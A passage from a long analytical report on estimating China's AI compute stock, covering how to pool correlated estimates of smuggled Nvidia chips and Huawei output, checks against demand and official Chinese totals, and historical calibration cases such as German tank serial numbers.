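The gap between the medians is a rough check on whether the errors are correlated. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's resale median is 700,000, which is 1.55 times as large. Given the width of the two ranges, the medians would typically differ by a factor of about 2.5 if the errors were independent, and about 1.5 if their correlation were 0.8. A single gap is weak evidence, since independent estimates are sometimes close by luck, but this one fits what we know about the shared inputs.

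These methods can give different answers, which is a reason to use more than one. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which correlations that people judged directly varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of questions. In the same experiments, averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. A correlation of 0.8 between ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale estimate seems reasonable.

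### Why removing shared evidence is better

Even a good guess at r only partly solves the problem. In an invented example, a newspaper report implies 400,000 smuggled chips, and three private sources, each as reliable as the report, imply 700,000, 800,000 and 900,000. Three analysts each average the newspaper report with a different private source, so they publish 550,000, 600,000 and 650,000.

The average of the published estimates is 600,000, but the average of the four sources is 700,000. Pooling the analysts gives the newspaper report half the total weight, when it should get a quarter. The correlation between the analysts' errors is exactly 0.5, so the formula for the effective number correctly gives 1.5 independent analysts, equivalent to three sources. This sets the right width for a range around 600,000, but the range should be centered on 700,000, and it would be narrower if all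 four sources had equal weight.

*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) is about combining experts' opinions that depend on each other because the experts share information. If the analyst can see what each expert used, they can avoid double-counting by going back to the evidence and counting each item once.

A guess at r is also risky if the estimates have different widths. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model that allows for dependence and found that the pooled result is quite sensitive to it. For two estimates with bell-curve errors, the best weight for the wider one is:

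weight = (σ₁² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the narrower and wider estimates on a logarithmic scale. They are about 0.59 for ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate and 0.70 for Epoch AI's resale estimate. With r = 0.7, the resale estimate gets a weight of 23% and the pooled median is about 500,000 H100e. With r = 0.95, its weight is −83% and the pooled median is about 310,000 H100e, well below both estimates.

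The negative weight makes sense if two analysts nearly always err in the same direction and one errs more, because the gap between their estimates then shows the direction of the error. Here the resale estimate, which is expected to err more, is the higher one, and this implies that both are too high. But the reasoning requires precise knowledge of r and of both widths, and all three are guesses.

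The smuggling estimates share sources, so they contain less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is Grunewald and Fist's, so it should not be counted separately. The main new evidence in ChinaTalk's 2025 figure, the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case, is also in Epoch AI's work. That leaves the gray-market reporting, the known diversions and the customs records. For Huawei, the separate counts come from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg and the Commerce Department, and neither Epoch AI's figure nor ChinaTalk's should be treated as an additional one.

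### When the shared evidence is hidden

Some analysts don't publish their sources, perhaps because they rely on confidential interviews. Researchers have recently tried to separate shared from private information by asking forecasters an extra question.

In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the unknown quantity is the sum of several independent signals, each with an average of zero. Every forecaster knows one private signal and one signal that all of them share. If there are many forecasters and they report only their estimates, no formula can guarantee a meaningful improvement over guessing zero.

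Asking one forecaster to also predict the other's report is enough to solve this. Suppose the shared signal is 100, the two forecasters' private signals are 20 and −50, and the true value is the sum of all three, 70. The forecasters report 120 and 50, which average 85. The first forecaster knows nothing about the second's private signal and so predicts a report of 100, which is the shared signal. Subtracting 100 from each report gives the private signals, 20 and −50, and adding both to the shared 100 gives 70.

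Real forecasters are less exact, so other methods use their predictions of one another as a correction. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, compares two formulas based on the average estimate and the average prediction of other people's estimates:

minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average prediction

neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average prediction

Shared information affects people's predictions of others' estimates more than it affects their own estimates. Both formulas therefore move the result away from the average prediction, and Rilling's neutral pivot moves it twice as far as the other formula does.

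In the newspaper example, the first analyst estimates 550,000 and has no better guess for what the other private sources imply, so the analyst expects the others to average 400,000 with 550,000 and publish 475,000. By the same reasoning, the other two analysts predict 500,000 and 525,000, which makes the average prediction 500,000. The minimal pivot gives 700,000, which is correct. The neutral pivot gives 800,000 because it gives the newspaper report no weight.

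This is consistent with Rilling's proof that the neutral pivot has a lower expected error than the average, because that proof is for very large crowds. One shared report should have almost no weight when there are hundreds of private sources, but it still deserves some when there are only three or four analysts, so the smaller correction is safer for them.

Rilling tested the methods on twelve existing experiments with 46 to 165 judges. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the average in all twelve and the lowest error of any method in eight. It reduced the typical error by 30% in one experiment with biased coins and by 12% for grocery prices, but by less than 1% for early-round basketball games. In the experiment most like chip smuggling, where the better-informed judges all had the same additional information, the neutral pivot reduced the error by 8%, and no method had a statistically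 significant advantage over the average. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) similarly describes recent gains from correcting for shared information as mild.

For AI compute, an organizer would have to ask the questions before anyone publishes, because ChinaTalk's prediction of Epoch AI's estimate is uninformative once ChinaTalk has read Epoch AI's report. Reading the analysts' documentation and code is usually a more practical way to find the evidence they share.

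### Pooling Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates

After removing duplicates, the analyst must still merge the remaining distributions. Epoch AI's smuggling report, for example, has two estimates to merge. Its diversion estimate, which scales up known cases, has a median of 530,000 H100e, and its resale estimate, based on dealers in China, has a median of 700,000. The results below weight the two equally and treat them as lognormal distributions with those medians and log standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.70, respectively, based on the published ranges.

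| Rule | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average independent draws | 680,000 | 300,000 to 1.6 million | Separate errors that partly cancel |
| Average the percentiles | 615,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million | Perfectly linked errors |
| Mix the distributions | 610,000 | 195,000 to 1.9 million | One estimate is right, with equal chances |
| Multiply the distributions | 605,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million | Two independent pieces of evidence |

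Suppose one run of a simulation draws 400,000 from the diversion estimate and 900,000 from the resale estimate. Averaging the draws gives 650,000, while mixing keeps one of the two, chosen by coin toss. To average the percentiles, the simulation draws a single percentile, such as the 80th, and averages the two estimates' values at that percentile. Multiplying uses no draws. It multiplies the two estimates' probability densities at each possible amount, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Amounts that are unlikely under either estimate therefore become very unlikely.

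For lognormals, multiplication has a simple form:

1 ÷ s² = 1 ÷ 0.66² + 1 ÷ 0.70²

This gives s = 0.48 for the pooled logarithm. The pooled median is between the two original medians, slightly closer to the narrower estimate's.

Epoch AI averages draws and gets 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because that estimate is based on more cases with specific quantities. A 60:40 split, for example, would lower the median in the table to about 660,000. The argument for the extra weight is not very strong, since the diversion estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. However, the extra weight has only a small effect.

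Epoch AI explains that averaging the draws raises the median and narrows the interval. The median rises because both distributions have long upper tails, so one very high draw pulls up the average. Averaging the logarithms of the draws would give an interval of about 275,000 to 1.35 million, almost the same as multiplying gives. Averaging independent draws and multiplying therefore rely on much the same assumption of independence, and most of the difference at the upper end comes from averaging on a linear rather than a logarithmic scale.

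The narrowing is harder to justify. The upper end of Epoch AI's combined interval is 5.5 times the lower end, compared with 8.9 times for the diversion estimate and 10 times for the resale estimate. Combining two estimates should reduce uncertainty this much only if their errors are nearly independent.

### Can two estimates of the same shipments be averaged?

Epoch AI averages the two estimates mainly because the same chips pass through both stages, diversion and resale, so the estimates should in theory roughly agree. Their distributions overlap substantially, which is at least consistent with this.

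Epoch AI acknowledges that some evidence on the two sides probably concerns the same chips. Averaging the two sides' estimates doesn't count those chips twice, but it also doesn't remove any error the estimates share, just as averaging two measurements of a table doesn't correct for a faulty ruler used for both.

The diversion and resale estimates rely largely on different assumptions. The most important guess for diversion is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, while the most important one for resale is how much an average vendor sells. The cases that appear on both of Epoch AI's lists come to about 9,000 H100e, or 3% of the diversion total. If a court found that prosecutors had exaggerated the Supermicro case, the diversion estimate would fall but the resale estimate would hardly change.

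The amount of overlap could even help estimate the detection rate. If a quarter of the chips that dealers sold during the H20 ban came from cases on the diversion list, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals in a second catch have marks from the first. The method requires caution here because large deals are more likely than small ones to attract both reporters and prosecutors.

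The two estimates probably still share some errors. Reporters and investigators could both miss a network that buys for one state-owned customer and never advertises. Both estimates also need an assumption about how many of the chips are Blackwells. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 between their errors seems more realistic than zero.

With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, averaging the draws gives an interval of about 240,000 to 1.7 million H100e. An analyst who prefers to multiply the distributions can make a similar correction by first raising each density to the power of k ÷ n. Two estimates with r = 0.5 have an effective number, k, of 1.33, so the power is 1.33 ÷ 2, or two thirds, and the interval becomes about 230,000 to 1.6 million.

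Multiplication without such a correction quickly produces overconfident intervals. Adding ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate as a third independent piece of evidence would narrow the multiplied interval to about 290,000 to 1 million, lowering its upper end by a quarter, even though the estimate contains almost no new evidence.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Mixing distributions means averaging probabilities. If one analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the total is below some value and another thinks there is a 30% chance, the pooled probability is 20%. The alternative is to average quantiles (percentiles). If the analysts' 5th percentiles are 200,000 and 300,000, the pooled 5th percentile is 250,000.

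The rules give nearly the same interval for Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates because the estimates are similar. Their results differ much more for Huawei. Epoch AI's interval for Huawei's 2025 output, based mainly on SemiAnalysis, is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's count comes to about 390,000, or an interval of about 330,000 to 460,000 if we give it the same relative width.

Averaging probabilities gives a pooled interval of about 345,000 to 600,000, with one peak near each analyst's estimate. Averaging quantiles gives 390,000 to 540,000, with a single peak near 460,000. The quantile average implies about a 5% chance that output was below 390,000, although Bernstein's count suggests a 50% chance.

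In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argue for averaging quantiles. This gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a lower variance. They also found support for averaging quantiles in growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The intuition is that good forecasters with somewhat different information should know more together than separately, so combining their forecasts should reduce uncertainty. Taylor and Meng point out that averaging probabilities tends to increase it, because disagreement between the forecasters widens the pooled distribution.

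The extra width helps if the forecasters are overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on data from 49 studies of expert judgment. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them. It rejected the accuracy of the equal-weighted average of probabilities in 2, about as many as we would expect by chance if that method were always accurate.

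Cooke's evidence seems more relevant to AI compute than a survey of economists who forecast the same published statistics every quarter, because compute analysts get little feedback and some of their ranges are already too narrow. Averaging probabilities also suits cases where analysts disagree about which source to believe. Frongillo and colleagues summarize earlier research as finding that averaging probabilities (linear pooling) is better for redundant information, while multiplying densities (logarithmic pooling) is better for independent sources.

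The weights should still go to sources, not analysts. If SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and Bernstein each got a quarter of the weight, and the first three had Epoch AI's distribution, the chance that Huawei's output was below 450,000 H100e would be 27%. If SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each got half, the chance would be 49%. SemiAnalysis may deserve more weight for other reasons, such as its greater detail, but not because more people repeat its count.

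Taking the median of several distributions doesn't avoid this problem either. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median can be better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and well calibrated. The median also limits the effect of a single analyst's extreme estimate. But if three of five analysts copy the same source, the median will be close to that source's estimate, whether it is right or wrong.

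### Weighting by past performance

Equal weighting doesn't account for some analysts being better than others. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, scores each analyst on test questions. The analysts give percentiles for quantities whose true values the organizer knows or will soon learn. They get more weight if the true values fall within their ranges about as often as their percentiles imply, and if those ranges are narrow. The organizer then uses these weights to average their probabilities for the real question.

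For example, if a well-calibrated analyst gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, about nine of the intervals should contain the true value. The chance that five or fewer do is about 0.2%, so an analyst with that result would get almost no weight, however narrow the intervals were.

The test rejected performance weighting in 3 of Cooke's 49 studies and equal weighting in 2. Performance weighting therefore did no better on accuracy. Its potential advantage is that it can produce narrower ranges without becoming overconfident.

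Good test questions for AI compute would be hard to find. Nvidia's next quarterly revenue from China is easy to check, but an analyst who forecasts it well may not know what share of smugglers get caught. Questions about the size of smuggling cases that prosecutors are about to make public would be more relevant, but there are few such cases.

Performance weights also don't remove shared errors. Two analysts who both rely on SemiAnalysis would do well on the same test questions and could together get most of the weight, so the organizer still has to check which analysts took their figures from the same source.

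### Getting more independent estimates

Ideally, analysts' estimates would share fewer sources to begin with. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, argued for training procedures that give experts relatively independent opinions, or else for pooling methods that model the dependence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of forecasting agents by dividing the evidence among them and having them exchange their reasons.

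For smuggled chips, one team could work only from court records, another from interviews with dealers, and a third from customs data. Each would write down its estimate before seeing the others'. An experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) suggests that this timing matters. Groups whose members started with the same bias made larger errors in all three versions of the experiment. A stronger shared bias also made participants give more weight to what their peers said, so discussion did not reliably correct the bias.

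The customs team can start with Juniewicz's $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, which doesn't depend on what dealers told reporters. The gap covers only one route, so the team would also need its own estimate, not drawn from the court cases, of what share of smuggled chips go through Malaysia.

A new estimate's weight should depend on how much new evidence it contains. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* relayed a claim by analysts that smugglers had moved up to 1.5 million Nvidia chips, which together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At Epoch AI's figure of 945 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.4 million H100e. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, although the claim may include chips that arrived in 2026. The pooled estimate could change a lot if the analysts found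 those chips by tracking data centers and electricity use, but it should change very little if they applied a lower detection rate to the same court cases.

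## Accuracy checks from demand, official totals and later disclosures

Nobody can audit China's AI chips, so analysts can't directly check the total of 2.8 million H100e. They can compare it with evidence that doesn't come from counting chips and look at how accurate similar estimates proved once better information came out.

### Working backwards from demand

The day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on the work that Chinese AI chips have to do. The result was also about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after both had finished.

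Corvino first estimated that inference keeps 237,000 H100e of chips busy at any moment. This total is a sum of guesses for each use, including 50,000 for AI services that companies buy for their own software, 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, and 30,000 for the recommendation systems of apps such as Douyin and Taobao.

The guess for companies starts from American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and that about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, this usage requires at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino added rough amounts for OpenAI's competitors and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total.

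Operators install more inference chips than they use on average, because demand falls at night and they need spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed that 55% of installed chips are busy at a given moment, which gives 431,000 H100e for inference. For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised that figure by half for likely underreporting. Adding estimates for other labs and models brought the national total to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80% use, it provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e.

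The last step multiplies this by five. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are in use, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%, and calculated:

chip stock = 558,000 ÷ share of chips in use

The result is 2.8 million H100e at 20%, 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Also varying the 55% across Corvino's range of 40% to 70% widens this to between 1.6 and 7.2 million.

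The calculation appears to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Only 237,000 inference chips and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 training chips are running. Dividing their total of 271,000 by the same shares halves the answer.

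| Share of chips in use | 558,000 ÷ share (H100e) | 271,000 ÷ share (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The published figure makes sense if the 20% is the share of chips that operators have installed and assigned to some workload. But then 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, which seems far too many. Even if the stock is growing very fast, a three-month delay leaves only about 25% of it not yet running.

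The number of tokens per chip is also very uncertain. According to *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026), an official survey counted about 21,100 trillion tokens in China in 2025. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per hour per H100e, processing them would take 3 million H100e running all year, more than the whole estimated stock. But Corvino also estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per hour per H100e, a rate at which the official total would take only about 190,000 H100e. The two rates differ by a factor of 16. Both could be right for some uses, because small models need much less computing per token than large ones, but an estimate of national demand needs an average.

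### Two totals of 2.8 million

It is unclear whether the two estimates measure the same stock. The chip count includes 1,026,000 H100e of rented compute. The demand estimate starts from workloads and arrives at the number of chips China has purchased, which would exclude rented ones, but some of those workloads presumably run on rented chips abroad. If the demand estimate covers only purchased chips, the comparable figure in the chip count is 1.8 million, and the demand estimate is more than 50% higher.

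Suppose the two totals cover the same chips and have independent errors. If the chip count's published range is right and 10% to 30% is a 90% interval for the share in use, the medians would be within 5% of each other about 9% of the time. If both estimates were three times as uncertain, this would happen about 3% of the time. The match therefore roughly triples the odds that the stated ranges are right rather than the wider ones.

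That is some evidence of accuracy, but only if the 20% was chosen independently of the answer. Corvino based it on conversations and the range other people proposed. At 15% the total would have been 3.7 million, and at 25% it would have been 2.2 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The demand estimate helps identify missing facts, such as how heavily Chinese chips are used, but it is too uncertain to confirm the chip count.

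### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's chip count links to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy. According to the comment, the speech gives China's AI compute at the end of 2025 as 1,590,000 petaFLOPS, or 1,590 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

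The same number appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan for the information and communications industry, alongside a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the state trade promotion body CCPIT, attributes the same number to the National Data Administration's annual report. These sources repeat one official figure, so they don't confirm one another.

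A speed in EFLOPS is hard to interpret without the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The plan gives its total without a format, but a Xinhua report on the Huanqiu website specifies FP16, or 16-bit numbers. The table shows how many H100s would provide 1,590 EFLOPS under three interpretations of the figure.

| Number format | One H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 1,590 EFLOPS |
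|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 23.7 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |

Only the 16-bit reading is plausible. The 32-bit reading would put China's compute above the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts for the whole world, and the 8-bit reading would put it below ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic chips alone. The 16-bit reading needs no further conversion, since the H100 and most of the other chips in these estimates are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

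Chinese agencies have not always used 16-bit numbers. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous year's report, gives 280 EFLOPS for all of China's computing power at the end of 2024, in 32-bit numbers. The nearly sixfold difference between that figure and 1,590 is not a meaningful measure of a year's growth, because the earlier figure uses a different number format and also includes ordinary computing.

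### Comparing the official total with the chip count

The official total should cover chips in China, so it should be compared with the sum of ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. The official total is 1.61 million H100e, 12% lower than that sum of 1.82 million. If operators don't report smuggled chips to the government, the official total should be compared with the sum without them, 1.36 million, and is 18% higher. The chip count passes this check either way, but the check can't settle how many chips smugglers brought in.

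An analyst might try to estimate smuggling by subtracting legal imports and domestic production from the official total, which leaves about 240,000 H100e. A 10% error in the official total would change this remainder by 160,000 H100e, and the remainder would also include any older chips that ChinaTalk left out.

Later and earlier official figures suggest that errors of this size are likely.

| Date | Official AI compute (EFLOPS) | H100e at 16 bits |
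|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The June 2025 figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). The two for 2026 come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Another Xinhua report (2026) specifies 16-bit numbers for the last figure and gives growth of 177% over the year, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS. The government therefore seems to treat the series as continuous.

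The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, and the increase of about 810,000 H100e is hard to explain by new chips alone. For the whole year, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at about 530,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates smuggling at 312,000. The June figure was probably too low. By then, China had received all 460,000 H100e of the legal imports, Huawei's 2024 output of 180,000 and perhaps half of its 2025 output. Those chips alone come to about 900,000 H100e, more than the official total for June. Installation delays or incomplete reporting could explain the difference, and either could still affect the December figure.

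A second official source gives a higher total for June 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, as saying capacity had reached 2.4 million petaFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), up 50.9% since the end of 2025. That growth rate implies the same 1,590 EFLOPS for December. The two official counts therefore agreed at the end of 2025 but differed by 10%, or about 220,000 H100e, six months later.

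The government can observe only part of the capacity directly. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPS and assign work to 96,000. If those figures also measure 16-bit performance, the platform could monitor 54% of the official total. The rest presumably comes from reports by companies and local governments, which may have reasons to exaggerate or to leave out banned chips.

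Despite these problems, the official total is a better check than the demand estimate. It doesn't rely on American court cases, gray-market reporting or SemiAnalysis's count of Huawei chips, so its errors should be largely independent of ChinaTalk's. It supports a figure between 1 and 2.5 million H100e for chips in mainland China, but provides no evidence about rented compute, the largest category in ChinaTalk's total.

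Official utilization data are harder to use. According to Xinhua, 71.4% of the capacity of China's computing facilities was in use in mid-2026. That rate covers all kinds of computing facilities, and it may treat capacity as used once a customer has reserved it, even if the chips are idle. Substituting it for Corvino's 20% without knowing the definition would be a mistake. Dividing Corvino's 558,000 H100e by 71.4% gives only 780,000, less than the domestic chips alone.

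The official series can also be used to check a forecast. Gu reported that in February 2025 the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur predicted China would have 1,037.3 EFLOPS of AI compute in 2025. The official figure turned out to be 53% higher. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but the forecast was given to five significant digits and would have needed a very wide range to include the official figure.

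### When Nvidia disclosed its sales

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips of its two main generations the company had shipped through October, excluding China. This let You and colleagues compare their model, which divides revenue by price, with Nvidia's own figures.

| Chips | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
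| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both together | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The model's estimate of the total number of chips is closer to Nvidia's figure than its estimates for Hopper and Blackwell separately, as we would expect if the model assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper chips. The errors cancel less well in computing power, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, 7% below Nvidia's 11.5 million.

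Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two dies in each chip separately, so the figure represented 3 million chips. An analyst who missed the small print would have concluded that the model's estimate was too low by more than half.

You et al. compare Nvidia's totals only with the model's central figures, so checking them against its 90% intervals takes some calculation. They assumed a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the first version of Blackwell and $38,000 to $49,000 for the second. With both prices at the low end, the same revenue would pay for about 2.87 million chips, still fewer than Nvidia's 3 million, so price uncertainty alone can't explain the difference. Nvidia's figure would just fit inside a 90% interval if Blackwell's revenue was also uncertain by about 12% in either direction, which is reasonable given how little Nvidia reveals about the split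 between chip models.

The Hopper total is easier to reconcile with Nvidia's disclosure, since prices about 8% higher would remove the difference. But this comparison isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI used the disclosure to set its price assumptions. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. After the correction, the estimated number of Hopper chips exceeded the number Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This probably improved the model, but it means that only the Blackwell comparison comes close to an independent test.

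Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. In the model, they account for about $126 billion of revenue, which would be 5 million chips at that price. Rounding, server parts and cheaper chips could each explain some of the gap. A company's own statement can greatly narrow an estimate but still leave some uncertainty.

Nvidia's figures exclude China, so the comparison tests only the method, not any Chinese total. It suggests an error of 10% to 15% for a company that publishes quarterly revenue. Estimates of Huawei's output should have larger errors because they lack that information.

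Another way to test chip counts is to compare the parts they require with the supply of those parts. In its data on chip components, Epoch AI estimates only about a 5% chance that the chips it counted for 2025 needed more high-bandwidth memory than the world produced. For advanced packaging, the chance is close to zero. This check can reveal a large overcount but not an undercount.

### Revisions and early forecasts

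The size of a revision indicates how much the earlier estimate depended on a few assumptions, though it doesn't show the true value. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, You et al. raised their estimate of the computing power of Google's TPU AI chips by 36%. Their estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, and of total cost by 3%. Most of the change came from assuming that Google had moved to more powerful chip models sooner. The estimate for Huawei has the same weakness, since SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree more about the mix of chip models than about the number of chips.

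Production forecasts can also be too low. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that manufacturers would make 1.1 to 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate that Amazon received about 2 million. This estimate has solid support, because Amazon said that a single site in Indiana would have 1 million of the chips running by the end of 2025.

The Supermicro news raised the median of ChinaTalk's 2025 smuggling estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. On a logarithmic scale, this increase is about three quarters of the revised estimate's standard deviation.

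The earliest forecast of large-scale smuggling was much lower than later estimates. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) predicted that Chinese smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its best guess for 2023 was hundreds, or possibly low thousands. In 2025, CNAS gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, which is above the whole predicted range.

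The later estimates would have surprised a reader who remembered only the forecast's "thousands to tens of thousands" of chips a year. The forecast looks better if we score the simulation behind it, which ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands under various plausible assumptions, because the later median is inside that range. However, the range was so wide that almost any result would have fallen inside it.

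The true number for 2024 is unknown, so this comparison checks one estimate against another. The best-documented shipments don't refute the forecast. Prosecutors explicitly traced about 29,000 H100e of Supermicro servers to China in April and May 2025, which would be about 12,000 chips if all of them were Blackwells. That is a lot for one group of sellers in two months, but a full year at that rate would still total tens of thousands of chips.

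### German tanks and Soviet warheads

The true size of some hidden stocks later became known. During the Second World War, one Allied group estimated German tank production from conventional intelligence, such as informants' reports, and another used the serial numbers on captured tanks. After the war, analysts could check both estimates against German records. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) describes the results and was written by Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who worked on the problem.

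| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8 times the actual figures. The estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high in the first case, and 10% and 4% too low in the next two.

In its simplest form, the method assumes that serial numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. If k captured tanks have a highest serial number of m, the estimate is:

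total = m + m ÷ k − 1

For example, if the Allies captured four tanks and the highest serial number was 60, they would estimate a total of 74. The four numbers leave gaps that average 14 unseen tanks each, and there is probably another gap of about that size above 60. In practice, the work was harder because the analysts had to find out how manufacturers numbered gearboxes and other parts.

Serial numbers were better evidence because the manufacturer had created them for its own purposes, so they contained no rumors or exaggeration. The captured tanks were also close to a random sample, which let the analysts calculate how many tanks they had not seen. Estimates of smuggled chips have neither advantage, since they depend on dealers' claims and on the cases that are discovered.

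The method might work for Huawei if it numbers its Ascend chips in order and outsiders can read enough of the numbers. It wouldn't directly count smuggled Nvidia chips, because their numbers belong to a sequence that covers legal sales too. Random inspections would suit that problem better. CNAS proposed that the US government register exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to prove that they still have them:

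inspections needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

If there are 1 million exported chips and 10,000 are missing, 229 random inspections have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If every inspected chip is where it should be, smuggling on that scale is unlikely. Newspaper reports cannot support this calculation, because nobody knows how likely a smuggled shipment is to be reported.

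Outsiders underestimated the Soviet nuclear arsenal. In September 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The New York Times reported that this was about 12,000 more than Western experts had generally believed, so their figure of about 33,000 was 27% below his. Outsiders never verified Mikhailov's number, but later independent estimates put the peak closer to 40,000, which would still make the Western figure about 18% too low.

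Satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines and bombers, and analysts could estimate how many warheads each carried. Warheads in storage, and those for short-range weapons, were much harder to see. Estimating compute from data centers poses the same difficulty, because a large data center has visible power lines and cooling equipment, but a warehouse full of servers looks like any other warehouse. In the two historical cases, reports about enemy factories led to a huge overcount, while a count based largely on visible weapons was too low by a much smaller factor.

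### How often stated ranges contain the truth

The published record on AI compute is too short to tell whether analysts' 90% intervals are reliable. A perfectly calibrated analyst still has a 27% chance of missing at least once in three tries, so a single miss like the Blackwell count is weak evidence of poor calibration. The best evidence on reliability comes from experiments and from fields with many more forecasts.

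In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people questions such as when the first hot air balloon flew. Participants gave a low and a high number and were supposed to be, for instance, 80% sure that the answer was between them. The answers fell inside much less often than that, mainly because people chose ranges too narrow for what they knew, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should have been. People were much less overconfident when they considered the low end and the high end separately than when they gave a single range.

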